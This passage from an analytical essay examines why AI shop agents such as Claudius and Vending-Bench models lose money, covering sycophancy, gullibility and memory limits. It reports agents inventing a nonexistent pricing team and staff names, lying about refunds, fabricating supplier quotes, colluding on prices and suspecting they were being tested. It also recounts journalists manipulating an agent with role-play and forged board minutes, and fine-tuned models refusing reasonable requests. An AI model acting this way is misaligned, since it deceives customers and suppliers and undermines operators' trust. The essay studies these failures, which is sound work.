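An agent that knew the cost would quote $60 for the cheap cube and $100 for the expensive one, and make $12.50 on average. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to quote $100 every time and make $10, so the missing information is worth $2.50. An agent that quotes $60 instead makes nothing. Of the $12.50 it gives up, $2.50 is due to missing information and $10 to a poor choice given what it believed. If it could have looked up the cost for less than $2.50, skipping the search was also a poor choice.

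Splitting Claudius's real losses like this would require knowing what it believed a cube cost before it quoted a price. Experiments can at least show whether models recognise that they need to look something up. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, without letting them start on it, and then recorded which tools the models used when they did the task. They scored the overlap between the chosen and required tools, with 100 as a perfect match. On tasks that were impossible without tools, one version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 for naming the tools but only 57.3 for using them. The version that reasons before answering scored 97.7 and 97.2 respectively.

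Other results in the experiment make it less clear that this is a reasoning failure that more reasoning fixes. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering, but it scored 98.6 for naming the tools and only 55.9 for using them. The first Qwen model's 98.7 is weak evidence that it knew when tools were needed, because it named tools for almost everything and scored 8.0 on tasks that needed none. GPT-5 is better evidence that a model can know it needs tools and still not use them. It scored above 94 for judging both the tasks that needed tools and the tasks that didn't, but only 81.5 for using tools where they were required. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the shop for part of the second phase, scored 92.6 for using them, even without extra reasoning.

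Whether a search is necessary also depends on the model, because one model may already know what another has to look up. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models answer 817 factual questions ten times each without a search tool. They counted a model as needing to search on any question it got wrong at least once. When they offered the tool, the models failed to make a needed search on 16 to 20% of all the questions.

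Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model needed to search. In the two models they traced in detail, most wrong decisions came in cases where the probe was right but the model did the opposite. Letting the probe force or block searches cut wrong decisions on the factual questions from 30.5% to 19.9% in one model and from 28.7% to 15.9% in the other. This supports the view that skipped searches are often failures to act on available information. But a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and the probe's signal was fairly weak on factual questions.

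In the cube sales, the missing price was a knowledge gap. The agent quoted without trying to find that price, which was probably a reasoning failure. Eagerness to please the customer may have contributed.

### Facts in plain view

In the Coke Zero case, unlike that of the onion contract, a customer supplied the relevant fact and nothing changed. Claudius may not have known at first about the free cola in the staff fridge, but ignorance can't explain why it kept the price at $3.00 after the customer pointed this out. Agreeableness doesn't explain it well either, since we might expect an agent eager to please to follow the customer's hint. Claudius may have drawn the wrong conclusion, or it may have lost track of the message before it next reviewed its prices. The price may also not have been a mistake, since leaving it alone made sense if people kept buying the cans.

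Okcu and colleagues found a starker example in a maze drawn in text, where the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the direction it had chosen. The whole maze was in its input, so it wasn't missing any facts.

Models do something similar in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions and found that in 3.1 to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model can mention the correct step as one of several options without concluding that it is right.

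*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a much larger gap in the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to spot hazards in cases written by physicians. A probe of the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. Subtracting the two figures is questionable because the first measures how well the probe ranks pairs of cases, while the second is the share of hazards the model flagged. The probe was also trained to find hazards, whereas the model may never have learned to use the same information for that purpose.

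### What intelligence could fix without new observation

Greater intelligence could help most with unused knowledge, because the model already has the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts it had stored but couldn't recall directly. If Seymour Cash's model had stored the onion law, a more careful version might have remembered it on its own.

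Reasoning recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts the models hadn't stored. Some of those recoveries may have been lucky guesses, or stored facts that the test had missed. A good reasoner can still work out some facts it never learned from those it knows. Someone who had never heard of eggs exploding in ovens could predict it from what steam does in a closed shell. But nobody could deduce from general principles that Congress banned onion futures in 1958.

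Agents also lack most local facts. An intelligent agent might guess that a San Francisco technology company gives its staff free drinks, but it would have to ask or look to find out which ones. It can also choose a plan that works reasonably well whatever the answer is.

A smarter agent would less often carelessly fail to look something up when it can. But looking something up gives the agent new information, and it requires a working tool or someone willing to answer. In the invented cube sale, thinking harder about what it already believes would raise the agent's average profit from $0 to $10. To earn the remaining $2.50, it has to find out what the cube cost.

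## Training to be agreeable

Claudius lost money on several concessions when it already had enough information to see that they were bad deals. For example, it gave away a tungsten cube for free, and telling it what the cube cost would not have helped. Trained agreeableness could explain these losses, and the way developers train assistants gives some reason to expect them to be agreeable.

### How approval can reward agreement

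A model can learn to agree with people from their judgements of its answers, even if nobody favours agreement on purpose. It can happen like this:

1. A user asks for something unwise or states something false. The model writes two answers, one that goes along with the user and one that objects.
2. A judge compares them. The agreeable answer tends to look friendlier and more complete, and the judge pays nothing if it turns out to be wrong. The judge may even share the user's mistake.
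3. The scoring model learns from many such choices. It sees which answer won but not why, so if going along with the user usually wins, it gives higher scores to answers that do so.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more inclined to go along with users. The habit can spread to conversations unlike any that a judge saw, such as a haggle over a metal cube.

Reinforcement learning, the last step, can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose judges pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time. In a scoring model, this preference usually becomes a gap d between the two answers' scores, where 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.6, so d is about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give higher-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(d/β). If β is 0.1,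 the odds rise nearly sixtyfold, and a model that went along with half of these requests before training goes along with about 98% of them afterward.

Real training only approximates this ideal, and the scores also reflect many other qualities. Developers also include cases where refusing earns the higher score, which is presumably why Claudius refused to explain how to make harmful substances but gave away a bag of chips.

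Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, explains that assuming the user is right can make an answer seem more helpful. It cites a finding that models do much worse at simple arithmetic after a user states that 1 + 1 = 956446. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a review of chatbots in psychiatry, reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task. Because the behavior wasn't limited to one system, they concluded that it probably reflects how developers train such models.

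Five assistants share this pattern, which suggests that training on approval contributes to it, but the assistants also have other things in common. All of them began as text predictors, which might pick up some agreement from ordinary writing, where people often reply to views they share. Comparing the same model before and after training on approval would show how much agreement that training adds.

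### Concessions in the office shop

Anthropic is cautious about blaming this training for what happened in its shop. In its first report, it introduced the idea with "we have speculated". In the second, it wrote "We suspect that many of the problems" came from training to be helpful, and compared the agents' business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Neither report describes an experiment that changed only the agent's willingness to please.

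Still, some details are consistent with trained agreeableness. When an employee questioned the staff discount, Claudius began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and promised to end the discount codes, but they were back within days. An agent that agreed with whoever had written last would behave like this. Claudius may instead have lost track of its own decision.

Andon Labs calls all the agents in its office machines "very sycophantic" and says one of their common mistakes is giving discounts against explicit instructions. During the "Happy Hour" that produced the $1 Cybertruck, a customer asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, if he could buy credit to spend later, and it offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked for 1,000 of those credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When he told it to do the maths correctly, it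 said he was absolutely right, calculated that he would get $50,000 of credit, and called this an incredible investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

The agent could see all the figures and, once corrected, multiplied them correctly, so ignorance of prices can't explain the sale. But Andon Labs blames poor general reasoning as well as a wish to please, and the agent's enthusiasm about "investment" suggests it may really have thought this was a good deal.

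A clearer case involves an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, asked it who made sure that prices were fair, and it described a pricing team that did not exist. When he asked for the team members' names, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had no actual names to give and that the user wanted some. It then named four people, including "Alex Martinez" as pricing lead. Andon Labs found that in practically all its examples of deception, an agent made something up to please a customer.

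Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible could get them back on track. Such a reminder contains no prices or other missing facts, which counts against a knowledge gap as the cause. But it could work by restoring a goal the agent had lost track of, or by making the agent think harder. An agreeable agent would also be inclined to go along with the reminder because it is a request from a person.

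One of Claudius's best-known mistakes doesn't fit this explanation. When a customer offered $100 for a $15 six-pack of Irn-Bru, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind for future stocking decisions. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85, so either agreeableness or the pursuit of profit should have led Claudius to accept. The reply was polite and avoided an outright refusal, but Claudius didn't make the sale. It may not have known the price of Irn-Bru and not looked it up, or it may not have recognized the message as a lucrative offer. Rerunning the conversation with the $15 price added to its input would help to tell which.

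### The AI chief executive

Anthropic's second phase added a manager to counteract the generosity. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that later approved the onion contract, set Claudius targets such as making no sales at a loss, and also had to approve financial decisions. Petersson recalls in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with Andon Labs' two founders, that they had prompted Seymour Cash very hard to be capitalistic and put profit first.

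Anthropic reports that after Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund loses the shop the entire sale price, not just part of it as a discount does. Anthropic says the business may have started making money despite Seymour Cash's decisions.

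The switch from discounts to refunds suggests that the agents were still inclined to give in and had found another way to do it. The figures don't prove this, because Anthropic does not say how many of the refunds customers were owed. A shop with more orders, or more late deliveries, would also pay more refunds. The approval rate of eight in nine is also hard to judge without knowing what Claudius had asked for.

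Seymour Cash and Claudius were the same underlying model with different instructions, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. The founders say Claudius would typically explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, according to Axel Backlund, the other founder, the two would settle on the same view of whatever they were discussing.

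Petersson suggests, only as a hypothesis, that "deep down they are still helpful assistants". When two copies talk for hours, their own messages fill the context window and crowd out everything from outside. He thinks this makes them drift back to the behaviour they learned in training, regardless of their instructions. Some conversations went on all night, and the founders woke to strings of emojis and messages about transcendence.

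That last detail fits the hypothesis poorly, since helpful assistants don't normally discuss eternity with their colleagues. Long conversations may make the models behave oddly rather than return them to their trained behaviour. A simpler explanation for the lenient decisions is that two copies find the same excuses convincing. One test would be to send each of Claudius's requests to a fresh copy of Seymour Cash that had never chatted with it. The fresh copies should refuse more often if long conversations cause the leniency, but approve about as many requests as before if shared judgement causes it.

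The problem may be fading. Backlund says in the Latent Space interview that more recent Claude models divide the work between them quite well, and that Claudius has become better at not quoting prices that are too low.

### Giving in and being fooled

In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try the shop in their newsroom. According to Joanna Stern's account, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the agent followed the rules strictly at first, when only a few colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All". Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and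 demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away, by which time it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the reporters got the second version, with a newer model and Seymour Cash in charge. It resisted them for a while. Long then produced a forged document saying that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers and all profit-making sales. Seymour Cash discussed the decision with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again.

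Another possible explanation is that the agents were gullible, meaning that they failed to doubt a false claim. This overlaps with agreeableness, because an agreeable agent tends to accept what people say, but a gullible agent would accept the claim even if nobody wanted it to. If the board really had suspended sales, Seymour Cash would have been right to obey. An agent that believed the minutes was trying to do its job with bad information, and training it to say no to customers would not necessarily have helped.

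The auditor test from the lamp shop would work here too. Someone could give the minutes to the same model in a separate conversation and ask it, as an outside auditor, whether they were genuine. If it spotted the forgery, the newsroom agents had probably been too accommodating to question the minutes. If it was also fooled, gullibility would be the better explanation.

The 140 messages about the Soviet Union look more like giving in, since a sensible shopkeeper would know without documents that it wasn't in Moscow. Barry's fake rule combined a false claim with a demand. Andon Labs' founders describe a purer case of gullibility, from the vote on what to call the chief executive. An Anthropic employee convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had cast every Apple employee's vote for his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to the count. Claudius only had to check a claim,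 not decide whether to grant a discount, although accepting the claim did please the person who made it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs offered Stern another explanation for the newsroom's success. The context window had filled up, they said, and the agent had lost track of its goals. Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, also told her that the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic's customers use.

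### A test that holds knowledge fixed

A medical experiment comes closer to isolating agreeableness than anything in the shops. *When helpfulness backfires*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied Codex, tested five models on drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The researchers picked 50 drugs, from very common to rare, and asked each model to write a persuasive letter telling people that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. This request makes no sense, because the two are the same drug. The models should have been able to detect that, since an earlier study had shown that they could match such names almost perfectly.

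GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Chen and colleagues then added two hints to the request. In one, they told the model that it was allowed to refuse and encouraged it to look for a logical flaw. In the other, they told it to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. The table shows how many of the 50 requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain request | With both hints |
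|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33 |

Telling the larger OpenAI models that they could refuse was enough to change their behavior considerably. With that hint alone, which contained no information about drugs, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. The hint had little effect on Meta's Llama models. Llama 3 8B refused far more often when given both hints, but in 33 cases it refused without saying what was wrong with the request, so it may have become more cautious rather than better at recognizing flawed requests.

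The researchers also briefly trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B further on 300 examples of the illogical drug requests paired with good refusals. For Llama 3 8B, this took less than an hour and would cost under $10 in rented computing. They then tested both models on cancer drugs that weren't in the examples. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100% of requests, with the correct reason given in 79% of cases. Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. The effect carried over to similar requests about singers, writers and places that go by two names, and scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

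But the extra training also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 such requests, some of which concerned real safety recalls, and the two retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of them. The researchers consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, though even an explained refusal might be a problem for a pharmacist who needs to send out a recall notice.

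The experiment rules out ignorance fairly well, but it doesn't fully separate agreeableness from unused knowledge. The models may not have thought about the two names while writing the letter, as with the people-pleasing onion agents and the law. Permission to refuse came with encouragement to look for a flaw, so it could have prompted the models to think. A cleaner experiment would test permission to refuse and a request to check for flaws in separate conditions. The premise also isn't quite impossible, because brand and generic versions of a drug can contain different inactive ingredients.

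These models are also old, and none of them was running a business. The experiment shows that an assistant can go along with a request that conflicts with what it knows, and that a sentence of instructions or a few hundred examples can largely prevent this.

### When the instruction is to do whatever it takes

By 2026 the most capable Claude models behaved very differently from Claudius, at least in a simulation. Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to its first vending machine test, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run its business. The instructions include "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

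Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017 in February 2026, beating the previous record of $5,478, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It did this partly by cheating people. Its tactics, as listed by Andon Labs and quoted in Inc., included price collusion, "lying to suppliers about exclusivity, and lying to customers about refunds".

When a customer asked for a $3.50 refund on a faulty product, Opus 4.6 said it would pay but never did. In its reasoning, it had weighed whether to be honest and written, "I could skip the refund entirely since every dollar matters". Claudius, which ran on an earlier model from the same company, had instead given strangers money it didn't owe them.

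Later Claude models were not much better about refunds. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid them all. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that when Opus 5 competed in the Arena in July, it paid customers $8.54 across six runs, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

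GPT-5.6 Sol still won. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for a third model, Kimi K3. The winner's refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so treating customers decently cost it little. Opus 5's widely quoted record of $11,182 is its average when playing alone, though some reports present it as a competition result.

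The agents also misled their suppliers. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get lower prices, while GPT-5.5 cited real ones. Fable 5, another Claude model, told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Models from other companies have since behaved similarly. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

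Dealings with competitors varied more. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices across the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported for it. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although Andon Labs had seen GPT-5.5 join price cartels in earlier runs. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". In separate simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels.

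Opus 5 was also an unreliable partner. It proposed or joined several pricing schemes and broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The three models Andon Labs tested in September did not collude.

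### Ruthless, gullible, or both

Opus 4.8 shows why agreeableness and gullibility are worth distinguishing. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the lies about refunds or the attempts to control competitors seen in recent Claude models. But Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It also accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

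Opus 4.8's trust in fraudulent suppliers seems to have been a separate weakness from the earlier shopkeeper's agreeableness. The model still joined in price-fixing, though less often than earlier models, and threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. A merely agreeable agent would be unlikely to make such threats. A post collected by Backlist notes that Anthropic's documentation for the model also describes poor resistance to hostile agents.

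Too much suspicion can also lose an agent money. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2 in November. Claude suspected that it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark's paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly, and it didn't get wholesale prices because it placed only small orders. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds.

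Greater capability alone doesn't explain either pattern. Opus 4.8 came after Opus 4.7 and was more honest but made less money. GPT-6 Sol did not collude, but it kept goods it hadn't paid for. It averaged $14,428, the second-best result so far, behind GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

### Why the same kind of model gave things away and then cheated

The office shop and the simulation differ in too many ways to show that developers have trained the agreeableness out of their models. Opus 4.6 was a much more capable model than the one that first ran the shop, and it had different instructions. Anthropic had told Claudius to "generate profits", which is much milder than telling it to do whatever it takes. Claudius also served colleagues who chatted, joked and pleaded with it all day, while the simulated customers mostly complained by email and could do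 little if the agent ignored them.

Andon Labs has tested the effect of the instructions separately. Petersson says in the Latent Space interview that the misconduct stopped when the company told models they would be scored only on how ethical they were, not on money. Prompts between the two extremes produced some misconduct, and less of it as the wording became less aggressive, though he doesn't give rates. The company also told a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, and the model behaved even worse.

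The second result makes it harder to predict how these agents would treat real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If models behave badly because they believe nobody will get hurt, they might treat real customers better. Petersson is not willing to rely on that, since a model might also mistake a real shop for a simulation. Andon Labs runs its real shops partly to find out how models treat real customers.

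The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same ones. Opus 4.7 refused every refund, GPT-5.5 paid every refund, and Opus 4.8 did not tell the lies that earlier Claude models had told. How developers trained these models must matter too. Petersson said that OpenAI's models were improving in this respect while Claude models were getting worse, but that was before GPT-6 Sol started keeping goods it hadn't paid for. Even one company's tests can give conflicting impressions of a model. TechFeed notes that five days before the reports about Opus 5's conduct in the Arena, Anthropic had announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models.

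The ruthless agents may also have been agreeable. Claudius had to please both the people who wrote its instructions and the customers who messaged it, and it tended to side with the customers. Opus 4.6 was told to make money no matter what, and it sided with whoever wrote its instructions. If so, training on approval produced a strong tendency to please someone, and the set-up determined whom. The results with milder prompts fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that has learned to win at whatever it is scored on and has no interest in pleasing anyone.

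Testing both models under both instructions would help to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could record a month of requests from an office shop, including the pleas for discounts, and present them to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6, once with the instruction to generate profits and once with the instruction to do whatever it takes. If Sonnet 3.7 stopped giving things away under the harsher instruction, its giveaways depended on what the instruction implied about its employer's wishes. If Opus 4.6 turned down the pleas even under the milder one, the newer training had probably weakened the tendency to please customers.

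## Limits of memory

Claudius promised to end its discount codes and then brought them back, possibly because the promise had dropped out of its context window rather than because it was agreeable. If so, an agent with no tendency to please people could have made the same mistake.

### How an agent remembers

When the text outgrows an agent's context window, the scaffolding has to remove something. The simplest method is a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text arrives. Another is to replace the older text with a summary written by the model. Summaries lose detail, and the losses build up when the agent summarises its own summaries. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each daily summary, it has about a 21% chance of surviving thirty of them (0.95^30).

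Many agents can also save notes outside the context window and retrieve them later, usually by name or by search. The search usually compares meanings, using a separate model that turns each note and the agent's query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, and the search returns the notes whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. For two embeddings a and b, cosine similarity is a·b/(|a||b|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The search therefore finds notes that resemble the query, which may not be the ones the agent needs.

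Suppose a café agent orders 2,000 napkins and is about to order more two weeks later. Its memory of the first order can fail at four points:

- **Never saved:** the order has left the window and the agent made no note of it.
- **Lost in summarising:** the note says only "ordered supplies from the wholesaler".
- **Not fetched:** the note is accurate, but the agent doesn't search for it, or the search returns something else.
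- **Fetched but not used:** the note is in the window, and the agent orders more napkins anyway.

Only the last case is a reasoning failure, because the model's input already shows that it has bought 2,000 napkins, and adding that fact again would change nothing. In the other three cases the fact is missing, so ordering more may be sensible. A more intelligent model might ask a barista to check the cupboard, but it couldn't work out the number from the same input.

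This distinction is less clear when an agent manages its own notes, because deciding what to write down takes judgement. An agent might record the weather every day but not its orders, and then buy a second batch of something it has already ordered. Leaving out the orders was bad reasoning, but the second purchase is still a memory failure, because the agent had no record of the first order when it made the decision.

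### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out whether memory limits make business agents fail. It dates from February 2025, before Claudius opened its shop, and tested nine language models on the same simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to keep the machine in place. It found wholesalers through a search engine and ordered by email, and another model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, product selection, day of the week and weather. A second agent stood in for a human helper, stocking the machine and collecting the cash.

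Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218, while four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than the $500 they started with. One person who played for five hours, with no more preparation than the models, made $844. All the models had runs that went badly wrong, typically after the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't.

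The agents had a sliding window of 30,000 tokens, or a little over 20,000 English words. They could also keep notes of any length in three places: a notepad, a store of labelled entries, and a collection searchable by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason anyway. The human player used the notepad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

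### Did full memory stop the sales?

Backlund and Petersson looked at memory in two ways. They first reran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with 10,000 tokens did better than those with 60,000, and they didn't use their notes noticeably more to make up for the smaller window.

For each model, they then compared the day its context window filled up and the day it stopped selling anything. The table gives the averages.

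| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper's abstract concludes that "these breakdowns do not stem from memory limits", but the main text makes the weaker claim that growing input length can't be the sole explanation.

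The correlation of 0.167 is based on nine models' averages and depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81, while leaving out any other single model gives a figure between about −0.08 and 0.19. Gemini 2.0 Pro has this effect because its memory filled about 62 days later than average, but its sales stopped about 26 days earlier than average. The correlation calculation multiplies these two differences for each model and adds up the products. Gemini 2.0 Pro's product is roughly −1,595, which cancels more than half of the other eight models' total of about +2,794.

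The Gemini 2.0 Pro row in the paper's table of results may be unreliable. The model's average net worth equals its lowest, $273.70, and its average number of sales equals its lowest, 118. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that, so the row probably comes from a single run.

But the 0.81 doesn't show that full memory stopped the sales. Dropping the one model that doesn't fit a pattern can make a pattern appear where there is none. Both columns also depend on how many messages an agent sends per day. An agent that sends more fills its window in fewer days, and it also reaches the limit of 2,000 messages in fewer days, which leaves it less time to sell anything. This alone could make the two columns rise and fall together.

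Failure can also affect how quickly an agent's memory fills. An agent that has stopped working on its task and only waits for the next day writes very little, so its context window fills slowly. This may explain why Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, took until day 111 to fill its memory.

Averages also obscure what happened in individual runs. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a sale, and the fifth did well, so the average of 15 days is probably not typical of any of them. Comparing the two dates within each run would be more informative.

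A full context window could harm an agent in two ways. It might overload the model with more text than it handles well, or it might make the agent forget, because old text has to leave as new text comes in. Backlund and Petersson were testing for overload. They point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days after its window filled, when its input was no longer growing. But forgetting begins only once the window is full, so a failure caused by forgetting would also come after that point. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled.

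The 51 days don't rule out overload either. If a full context window gave an agent a 2% chance each day of going off course permanently, the agent would last 50 days on average after the window filled.

The test with different window sizes is better evidence because it changed the memory directly. If forgetting were the main problem, the agents with 10,000 tokens should have done worst, but they did best, which points towards overload. However, the test used one small model with five runs per window size, and in the standard version only two of the model's five runs ended with more than it started with, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking.

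In 2026 Backlund described the experiment rather differently from the abstract. He told Latent Space that almost the main lesson of the first Vending-Bench was that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", and that AI companies weren't yet training models for long inputs. The remark fits the result with different window sizes, though it is a recollection and adds no new data. The windows tested were also small compared with the 100,000 to 2 million tokens the models could accept. Backlund says that newer models survive the full simulated year in Vending-Bench 2 every time, but its scaffolding is also different.

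A cleaner experiment would save an agent's state shortly before it goes wrong and restart it in two versions. One would cut irrelevant old text from the context window, and the other would restore a dropped fact that the agent needs, such as a delivery date. If the first change prevented the mistake, the window was overloaded, and if the second did, the agent had forgotten something.

### Gloves and napkins in Stockholm

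Andon Labs has blamed forgetting for some of the purchases at its Stockholm café. According to Brooks, the agent Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café. It ordered far too much bread on some days and on others missed the bakeries' deadlines, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, told Brooks that the limited context window was the likely cause. Once old orders are out of the window, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

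Limited memory could plausibly explain the napkins if Mona bought them in several batches, each time unaware of the last. It explains them less well if Mona ordered all 6,000 at once, since that is too many for a tiny café regardless of earlier orders. Brooks doesn't say which happened. For memory to explain the missed deadlines, Mona would have to have forgotten when the bakeries stop taking orders.

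Other purchases don't look like forgetting. In the account Willison quotes, Mona bought the 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove in its first week of ordering, when it had little history to forget. It bought the canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling too fast, so it had remembered the problem but chosen a bad solution.

Andon Labs could test its explanation with the café's records by checking whether the earlier napkin orders had left Mona's context window before it placed the next one, then rerunning that decision with its order emails restored. The rerun should leave out a count of the napkins in stock, because Mona may never have had one, and supplying it would also fill a gap in knowledge. The same checks would help show whether Luna, the store manager that forgot a policy it had written, never saved the policy or failed to retrieve it.

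Better memory would probably not have made the café profitable. It took in more than $5,700 between mid-April and 11 May, or a little over $200 a day. Tuutti reported that most days in November brought fewer than ten purchases, so the average customer would have had to spend more than $20 to match those early takings. Remembering old orders would reduce waste but wouldn't bring people in. A longer context window would also raise Mona's running costs, because providers charge for every token the model reads.

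### Bypassing one stage at a time

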